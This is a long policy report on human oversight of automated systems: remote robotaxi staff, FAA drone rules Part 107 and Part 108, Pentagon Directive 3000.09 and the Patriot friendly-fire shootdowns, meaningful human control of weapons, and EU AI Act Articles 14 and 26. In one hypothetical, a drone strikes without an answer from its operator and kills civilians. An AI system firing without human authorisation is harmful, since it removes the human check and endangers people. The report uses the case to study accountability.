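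NHTSA can impose conditions on remote staff without a new law, at least when a company needs its permission. According to Zoox's letter, the exemption under which its robotaxis operate expressly allows remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. In July 2026 federal regulators approved robotaxis without steering wheels, so nobody on board can serve as the driver or fallback. If one of these cars blocks a street, a police officer cannot get in and steer it away. When its software cannot handle a situation, the car depends on remote staff, for whom Congress has not yet set any qualifications, or on a crew to retrieve it.

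## Drones in the United States: from the remote pilot to the operating company

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current rules for small civil drones make one certified pilot responsible for each flight. Its proposed rules for long-distance drones would drop the licence requirement for the people who oversee them and move most of the responsibility to the company operating the drone. The FAA was proposing this change while Congress was considering whether people who advise driverless trucks need a commercial licence. Neither the current nor the proposed FAA rules cover military drones.

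### One pilot, one drone, always in sight

The current rules are Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA adopted in FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). They apply to drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). Five sections contain most of what matters for the person flying:

- Certificate (section 107.12): the pilot must hold a remote pilot certificate. Someone without one may fly only under the direct supervision of a certified pilot who can take over immediately.
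- Responsibility (107.19): every flight has a remote pilot in command, who must make sure that the drone would pose no undue hazard if control were lost "for any reason".
- Line of sight (107.31): the pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, must watch the drone with unaided eyes throughout the flight.
- Number of aircraft (107.35): nobody may be in command of more than one drone at a time.
- Waivers (107.205): the FAA may waive the last two rules, among others, for an applicant who shows that the flight would still be safe.

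The remote pilot's role comes from crewed aviation. In guidance reproduced by Rupprecht Law, the FAA explains that the remote pilot is "directly responsible" for the operation and has final authority over it, like the pilot of a crewed aircraft. But a remote pilot certificate is much easier to get than a crewed pilot's. Applicants must be at least 16 and pass a multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace and weather, but they don't have to show an examiner that they can fly.

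The American Gas Association (2025), whose members use drones to inspect pipelines, says that early flights beyond visual line of sight depended on restrictive waivers of section 107.31 or, for more advanced operations, on exemptions from other aviation rules. The FAA started test programmes in 2017 and 2020 and convened an advisory committee, which recommended standard rules in March 2022.

Section 107.205 forbids the FAA to waive the line-of-sight rule for a company that carries other people's goods for pay. Delivery companies that fly drones out of sight have therefore had to qualify as small airlines, with exemptions from the requirements that do not suit an aircraft without a cockpit.

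### The proposal to make the company responsible

The FAA published its proposed Part 108 in August 2025. Congress had told it to issue a final rule within 16 months, by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA had not issued the final rule as of 3 December, and that the White House office that reviews regulations had had the text since 10 July. The rest of this section describes the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

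The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two approvals a company could apply for to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A permit would cover lower-risk work and come quickly, with limits on the weight and number of drones (55 pounds and 100 drones for package delivery). A certificate would allow larger or riskier operations after a thorough review, and the company would need a formal system for managing safety. Either way, the FAA would have to approve the area where the company flies.

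Each company would fill two positions. The operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including whether staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators would oversee individual drones and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes this as moving responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the organisation and its managers.

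A flight coordinator would also have much less control over a drone than a Part 107 pilot. According to *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a summary of the public comments by the law firm DLA Piper, coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and would not fly the aircraft directly. In Koopman's terms, a coordinator would be a supervisor and a responder but not an operator. Critics read the proposal as effectively ruling out manual flying, even for companies whose skilled pilots do it now.

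The government would check coordinators' backgrounds more closely than their knowledge of aviation. The Transportation Security Administration could require a fingerprint-based criminal record check, an immigration check and a check against its watchlists. The company would train coordinators itself, and no government examiner would test them. FLYING reported that drone companies also complained about the security checks, because so many kinds of staff would have to go through them.

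### A delivery drone lands in a garden

Suppose a software fault erases the route of a drone carrying a parcel across a suburb. The drone cannot reach the customer or find its way back, so it lands in the nearest open space, someone's garden, and breaks $800 worth of greenhouse glass. Part 107 requires the pilot to be able to see the drone, so the flight would have to be short, but under Part 108 the flight coordinator could be in another city.

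| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the duty to act | The remote pilot in command | The company, through its flight coordinator |
| Who could act | The pilot, who could steer the drone away from the greenhouse by hand | The drone, and the coordinator if a suitable command exists |
| Who reports it | The pilot, within ten days, because the damage exceeds $500 | The company, which must report unplanned landings as well as damage above $500 |
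| Whom the FAA could penalise | The pilot, and sometimes the employer | Mainly the company |

Under Part 107, the FAA can suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate, and since 2024 it has been able to fine drone operators up to $75,000 per violation. It can also act against the employer, because federal aviation law counts anyone who causes or authorises a flight as operating the aircraft. But the rules name the pilot as the final authority over the flight, so the pilot is the obvious person to pursue.

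Holding the pilot responsible is fair if the pilot saw the drone descending towards the greenhouse and did nothing, but less fair if the employer had loaded faulty software onto the drone that morning. The duty in section 107.19 covers a loss of control for any reason, including reasons the pilot could not have known about, so the pilot could become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Part 107 limits this injustice by also giving the pilot real control, with one drone to watch, in plain view, and a way to direct it.

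Under the proposed Part 108, the coordinator might see an alert and have no useful command to send. For example, a drone that has lost the way to its base can't follow a command to return there. The company chose the software, decided how the drone responds to failures, and wrote the coordinator's instructions, so it makes sense for the company to answer to the FAA. The proposal would require the company to have procedures for a lost connection, but a drone can lose its route while still connected, and the company would need to have planned for that too.

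Holding the company responsible works less well when the coordinator is at fault. Suppose the coordinator could have diverted the drone to an empty car park but was watching television, as Vasquez apparently was in Tempe. The FAA could penalise the company for poor training or supervision, and the company could dismiss the coordinator. But the coordinator would have no certificate to lose and could apply for the same job at another drone company the next day. The proposal already requires companies to record who was assigned to each flight. The FAA could also keep a register of people whom companies had removed for serious misconduct, which would address the problem without requiring coordinators to hold a pilot's licence.

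Neither set of rules determines who pays for the glass, so the homeowner would have to claim from the company or its insurer under state law.

### How many drones can one person supervise?

Part 108 would replace the limit of one drone per pilot with a rule that a company may not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage, both in normal conditions and in an emergency. The proposal sets no number, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. Congress's truck bill would similarly leave the ratio to later study.

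Waivers of section 107.35 already let one pilot fly hundreds of drones in a light show. This is weak evidence about deliveries, because the drones in a show follow a rehearsed programme over a closed area for a few minutes, and the pilot mainly has to decide whether to stop the whole show. Delivery drones fly to different places and can run into different problems. In a panel discussion reported in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, industry experts wanted the FAA to base its requirements for supervisors on how well the technology has performed in practice. They also worried that the new rules might remove some freedoms that waivers now allow.

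Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and then with two. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch for system failures. An autopilot and spoken alerts each improved their performance by reducing interference between these tasks. So even a second drone is a burden if the pilot has to fly both, and the number of drones one pilot can handle depends heavily on which tasks are automated.

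Cummings and Guerlain (2007) studied a job closer to the flight coordinator's. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves, and redirected them when new targets appeared. People supervising 16 missiles performed significantly worse on three measures and understood the situation less well. Performance also dropped when people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Parcel drones are very different from missiles, but a regulator could measure the share of time people are busy in any control room.

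A formula from robotics, called fan-out, shows why that matters. It divides the time a drone can manage alone by the time a person needs to help it, then adds one. If each drone needs help after 10 minutes on its own, and helping takes 30 seconds, one person can in theory handle 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21 drones, but would be busy every second of the shift. Keeping the person busy less than 70 percent of the time reduces the number to 14.

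Even this figure is probably too high, because the formula leaves out the time drones spend waiting for help. Several drones may need help at once, and a person needs time to notice a problem and understand it. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added these delays to a simulation of drone supervision, the number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67 percent. It still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated system where the person dealt only with exceptions, because people were slow to realise that a drone needed help. These reductions would lower the 21 drones in the example to about 7 and 13 respectively.

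The hardest case is a shared failure, as in the San Francisco blackout. If all 21 drones lost their routes at once, the last one would wait ten minutes for help, and unlike a car, it could not stop on the ground while it waited. Drones of the same model are also likely to make the same mistake. In comments to the FAA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA (2025)) cited two Amazon delivery drones that hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Nobody was hurt. To prevent the second crash, a coordinator would need to notice the first and divert the second drone in time. A command that stops every drone in an area would help more than assigning fewer drones to each coordinator.

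As with Germany's technical supervisors, testing how the company handles such a failure would therefore be more useful than a fixed cap on drones per person. The proposed standard mentions emergencies, which gives the FAA a basis for requiring such a test. But unless the FAA publishes what it accepts, it will struggle to prove after a crash that a company assigned someone too many drones.

### Should the pilot's certificate go?

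The FAA's main reason for dropping the certificate is that pilots would have little left to do. It wrote in the preamble to the proposal, as quoted by the training company Pilot Institute, that as drones become more autonomous "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". It also argued that a drone has nobody on board who could take control.

The second argument is weak, because a Part 107 drone also has nobody on board and the FAA still requires a certified pilot for it. The Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, a group of 39 unions whose members include airline pilots and air traffic controllers, makes a better point about the first argument in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight"* (2025). A pilot's traditional duties include avoiding other aircraft, dealing with air traffic control and monitoring instruments, and the unions argue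 that whoever oversees the drone still has many of these duties, at least in part. They want that person to have training and certification equivalent to a commercial pilot's.

The unions also objected to the amount of experience proposed. The FAA suggested five hours of supervised flying and would let companies count hours flown in training. The unions said airlines and charter companies require at least 25 hours of actual commercial flights with a check pilot. Five hours does seem low if one purpose is to see how a coordinator reacts to faults, because a reliable drone may not have any in that time. But it might not have any in 25 routine hours either, so simulated emergencies would probably teach more than either amount of routine flying.

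In its comments, Pilot Institute compared coordinators to airline dispatchers, a closer match than airline pilots. Dispatchers never fly the aircraft, but they must hold a federal certificate and complete 200 hours of approved training (DroneXL, 2025). Pilot Institute proposed that coordinators hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights out of sight. The company sells courses for the Part 107 test, so it would profit from this requirement. The comparison is still a good one, because the FAA evidently thinks that some jobs need a certificate even if they don't involve flying.

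Some drone companies also want to keep the pilot. DroneUp, a delivery company, opposed removing the role and called "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title. At a minimum, it wanted training modelled on the rules for the specialists who monitor air-ambulance helicopter flights from a control centre. According to DLA Piper, other operators told the FAA that without manual control they would lose human intervention as a last safeguard.

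The value of that safeguard depends on the flight. A skilled pilot inspecting a power line with one drone can probably do better by hand than with a menu of commands. Someone supervising a dozen drones who suddenly has to steer one by camera, over a delayed connection, may well make things worse. The FAA could allow manual control where a company can show that its staff have the training, connection and time to use it.

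The existing certificate would not settle much of this, because it proves only that someone passed a written test, mostly about flying a single drone within sight. It does set a common minimum of knowledge, and the FAA can revoke it. A list of shared concerns published by AOPA (2025) accepts either licensing for supervisors, coordinators and maintenance staff or a defined training standard that every company must follow. A common standard with an independent test would meet most of the objections and cost far less than a commercial pilot's licence. The company should remain responsible for the operation either way, since even a well-qualified coordinator cannot fix bad software.

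AOPA's own comments focus on the duty of pilots in crewed aircraft to avoid drones. Under the proposal, a drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting its position, except in areas such as the airspace around major airports. At least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and so cannot carry the standard broadcasting equipment. AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University which found that pilots near airports would usually fail to see a small drone, and that their chance of seeing the smallest models was well under 10 percent. The FAA would therefore be giving these pilots a duty they usually cannot perform. The drone company is better placed to pay for sensors, although AOPA's members have an interest in that outcome.

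The FAA must respond to significant objections when it issues the final rule. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period for *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, but it asked only about right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible, not about certificates.

### Europe keeps both the pilot and the company

The European Union's drone rules, in Regulation 2019/947, divide duties between a remote pilot and an operator, usually a company. Most flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into the "specific" category. For these, the operator normally has to assess the risks and get an authorisation from the national authority. It must also set procedures, make sure its staff are competent, and name a remote pilot for each flight. The pilot must be fit to fly, know the operator's procedures, and end the flight if continuing it could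 endanger people, property or other aircraft.

If the drone landed in a garden in Lyon, the authorities could therefore examine whether the pilot should have ended the flight sooner and whether the operator had planned for the drone losing its route. This looks fairer than holding one party responsible for everything, provided the pilot had some way to intervene.

The European regulation also covers autonomous operations, which it defines as those in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. The operator does not have to name a pilot for these flights, but it must make sure that the pilot's responsibilities and tasks are properly allocated for every phase of the flight. A European company could end up with something close to the FAA's flight coordinator, but it would first have to decide who or what performs each of the pilot's duties.

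## Autonomous weapons: human judgment required of commanders and operators

In the United States, armed drones come under Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The central requirement of the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a licence or set a supervision ratio or a minimum time for a decision.

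The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials defend the word's flexibility because a missile-defence battery and a tank-hunting drone need different kinds of supervision. That is reasonable, but an operator cannot tell from the directive whether a person must approve each shot, watch and be able to veto shots, or only decide to switch the weapon on.

### Where the human may stand

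Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version used the term "human operator". Dropping "human" makes little difference as long as the definition requires an operator to be a person.

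A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey has distinguished five levels of human control over an attack. The directive permits all five, although it treats them differently.

| What the person does | Type of weapon under the directive | Review by senior officials |
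|---|---|---|
| Chooses the target and starts the attack | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| Chooses from a list of targets that software suggests | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Approves a target that software has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Has a limited time to veto the attack | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Does nothing after switching the weapon on | Autonomous | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment |

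Firlej and Taeihagh report that American delegates at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons said an operator who was "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" would be exercising little judgment, if any, despite controlling every aspect of the weapon. The delegates added that automation can be a way to implement human judgment. A commander who studies an empty stretch of sea and then releases an autonomous weapon there may have thought harder about the attack than someone who approves 50 strikes in an hour. This is why the United States prefers to speak of judgment rather than control.

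The argument is sound, but the directive does not follow it consistently. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous even if its operator only presses the button by reflex, and that exempts it from senior review. The general duty to allow for human judgment still applies, but the most senior officials do not have to check whether the operator will have time to exercise that judgment.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. This exclusion has become more important. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. A regulator would want to know how long people spent on each decision, but that can't be worked out from the average because many people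 worked in parallel.

Early in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A person approving such a target can catch the mistake only if they have time to check and a second source to check against. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would close the gap.

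### Duties on the people around the weapon

Most of the directive's specific duties fall on people far from the weapon's use, such as its designers. They must build an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by showing clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The interface must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator.

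The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to deceive it. Testing must also be realistic and continue after software changes.

Operators and anyone who authorises or directs an attack must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive sets no penalties of its own for failing to do so.

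The directive also accepts some risk, since it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It expressly says that this does not mean never engaging a target. Civilian regulators make similar trade-offs, but the people a robotaxi puts at risk live under the government that approved it, unlike many of those at risk from a weapon.

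Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The three officials check the design, the plans for testing, the risk to people and things that are not targets, and the legal review. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review.

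Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision made this process much clearer, with a flowchart and a working group, but added no major new limits. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law on notice of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through it. Some secrecy is unavoidable because an enemy could exploit the details, but the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it had approved, rejected or sent back for changes without describing any of them.

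### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shows how little a human operator can add under bad conditions. Its radar tracks objects in the sky and its software classifies them. Crews can let it fire automatically or decide themselves whether to fire.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and its crew believed the missile was attacking them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they got no answer to the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft.

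The British Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad and did not match the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it was working without its normal links to headquarters, and nobody with a wider view of the sky could correct it. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

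A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. Then, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, although none existed. Their launchers were on standby until an order came to make them ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to shoot.

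The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, issued the official American review in January 2005. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky, and that Patriot's way of operating was too automatic. The Army had designed that way of operating for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

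That ratio makes trust dangerous even when the software is very accurate. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would be 99.99 percent accurate but would still raise about four false alarms in 41,000 flights. A crew that trusted all 13 alarms would be shooting at friendly aircraft nearly a third of the time.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system. The Army later improved the software that classifies targets and the way batteries share data. But more control helps only if operators can use it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in 2017 that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

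Several parts of Directive 3000.09 would have addressed these failures. Under its training standard, the Army could not teach crews to trust the system without also teaching them when it is likely to be wrong. The realistic testing it requires would have included many friendly aircraft. An interface that showed what the system would do might have warned the crew on 2 April that making the launchers ready would cause them to fire.

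But a weapon like Patriot could probably still avoid senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select "materiel" targets (equipment, not people). The exemption makes sense for incoming missiles, which leave no time for debate, but in 2003 the Patriot's targets turned out to be crewed aircraft.

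### Has the directive changed in 2026?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says that earlier governments held back military AI with "undue bureaucracy". It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. It also keeps commanders accountable, but does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

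The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. A week after the order, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, including less testing and less room for human judgment. Among other questions, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026).

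A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not say this, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes one that attacks with nobody in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had corrected the same misunderstanding before the 2023 revision. If the people who apply the policy wrongly believe it requires a human in the loop, they may not notice when a weapon operates without one.

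In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control if something failed. Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses.

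These requirements would come much closer to defining the human's role. For example, a person could hardly supervise a drone that hunts for targets beyond radio contact. The draft would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two thirds.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported that some Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

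### Human control over every attack

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter rule than the American one. In 2013, the British organisation Article 36 proposed that the law require meaningful human control over each attack. Operators would need enough information about the target and its surroundings, a person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would be accountable for the result.

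Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, develop the idea into a more flexible rule and give humans three roles in any attack. As a "fail-safe actor", the human can stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the human can answer for a breach of the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human, rather than a machine, decides whether someone dies.

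The two scholars would require a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets by default. States could agree internationally on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, if less control would still preserve all three roles. This avoids a long argument over what "autonomous" means. The Pentagon's definition covers both Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and its Harpy NG drone. Hardly anyone objects to Iron Dome, but the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and civilians may have moved next to the radar by the time it strikes.

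One objection is that human approval slows a weapon down and so removes much of its advantage. This objection is strongest for missile defence, where Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach could allow an exception. But diplomats spent 13 years discussing whether to write any rules, so they are unlikely to approve exceptions quickly. In the meantime, a country facing a new kind of drone swarm might have to break the rule or lose a base.

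The accountability role also risks creating a "moral crumple zone", a person who is held accountable without enough time or information to change the outcome. The proposal guards against this by requiring the same humans to act as a fail-safe, but a state could easily keep their formal approval without giving them enough time to think. The rule would therefore need to set minimum conditions for the operator, such as time per decision and independent information about the target.

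People also make terrible mistakes without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. He authorised his men to fire because radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI might have caught the contradictions in this information, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

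His case for combining the two is persuasive, but he is too optimistic in describing the sky as structured and predictable enough for machines. The Patriot crews operated in that environment, and their main difficulty was telling friends from enemies, which an uncluttered background does not solve.

### Control by planners and designers

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks both sides focus too much on the operator. She imagines a drone that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer and kills six civilians.

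Whether the operator had meaningful control mattered less than earlier decisions about the drone's design and use. Somebody designed it to treat silence as consent. A campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas, then sent it to one that was 15 seconds from people's homes. Trabucco therefore looks for human control at three stages: design, operational planning, and the engagement itself. She points out that even the display affects the last stage. An operator may approve a target labelled 95 percent likely to be hostile, but hesitate if the screen presents the same estimate as a one-in-twenty chance that it is not.

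This fits the Patriot cases well. The crews made the final decisions or failed to prevent them, but other people had set the broad criteria, sent a battery to war without its communications, and trained crews to trust the system. Better decisions at those stages could have saved all three airmen without requiring anyone to think faster.

Responsibility may be shared so widely that nobody carries enough of it. Trabucco calls this the problem of many hands. She does not say how much control would be enough at each stage, and she rejects the idea that the three stages simply add up to meaningful control. Planners also cannot foresee every school or wedding that the weapon might endanger. A workable rule would make a named person answerable for each early decision, such as where the weapon may operate and what it does when nobody replies. It would still require someone to be able to call off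 the attack.

### The Geneva talks and the agreement with China

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they did not agree on what a person must do to exercise that responsibility.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft the rules. The governments left open whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

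A non-binding text could still be useful if it were specific. For example, armies could adopt a rule that a weapon must never treat an operator's silence as permission, even if no treaty required it. A binding treaty that required only "appropriate" human involvement would let each state decide what that meant, as Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon decide.

The same month, President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means approving each target or only switching the weapon on. If it means approving each target, the United States has promised more than its own directive requires.

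## The European Union's AI Act and Machinery Regulation: human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, describes in more detail than the Pentagon's directive what a human overseer must be able to do. It excludes military systems and applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, but it will make human oversight a legal duty for many other risky uses of AI. The Act places that duty on companies and public bodies, and places no duties on the overseer.

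The duty applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets welfare benefits, identifying people by their faces or managing road traffic. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that an independent body must assess under one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

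### One company builds the controls, another chooses the person

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it at work. According to *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, providers are responsible for the basic tools of oversight, and deployers assign people to oversee the system.

The provider's side is in Article 14. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Either way, the overseer must be able to:

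- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a system recommends;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar control that brings it to a safe state.

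A regulator could test most of these abilities, for example by timing how long people take to stop the system. The requirement on automation bias is weaker because people need only remain aware of the tendency, and awareness may not help much. In Volvo's test-track experiment, explaining the system's limits to drivers beforehand did not prevent crashes. The article's general requirement is that oversight be effective, and a warning on the login screen does not meet it if nobody's behaviour changes, though a provider might argue that the warning is enough.

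AI decisions can also be difficult to interpret. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites practitioners who point out that people do not always judge these decisions well, partly because it may be unclear how a model reached its result.

A stop button is simple for software that ranks job applications. But switching off software that controls traffic signals could leave the junctions dark, so the provider has to design a fallback, such as fixed timings.

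The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must tell workers and their representatives.

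Authority may be the most useful of the four requirements for the overseer. If an official needs a manager's signature to overrule the software but can accept its recommendation with one click, the official will probably accept too many recommendations. Support should include time. If a benefits office gives one official 200 flagged cases in a seven-hour shift, the official has about two minutes per case, even with no breaks.

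The Act does not say whether two minutes is enough. It has no equivalent of Germany's engineering degree requirement for technical supervisors or California's licence rules for remote drivers, and it does not limit working hours or the number of systems each person oversees. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff. General wording is understandable in a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but it gives an inspector little to measure. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI.

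Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

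The word "separately" matters because it can affect how many false matches both reviewers accept. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about 4 of the 100. But if the second reviewer can see that the first approved the match, or both trust the same misleadingly high confidence score, the number could be close to 20.

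The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so people may lose the second check where they need it most. The need to act before a second reviewer is available, such as when a suspect is boarding a train, is a good reason to exempt urgent cases but a much weaker one for exempting a whole field.

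### What the Act leaves to other laws, and when it applies

Cars, aircraft and farm tractors have their own EU approval laws, listed in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to high-risk safety components in these products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes new rules under those approval laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this obligation to more of the civil aviation rules.

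Article 14 may therefore influence what future cars and civil drones must show the people supervising them. Article 26 is not one of the technical requirements, so the Commission has no similar obligation to make robotaxi companies assign competent and well-supported remote staff, and that duty is left to laws like Germany's.

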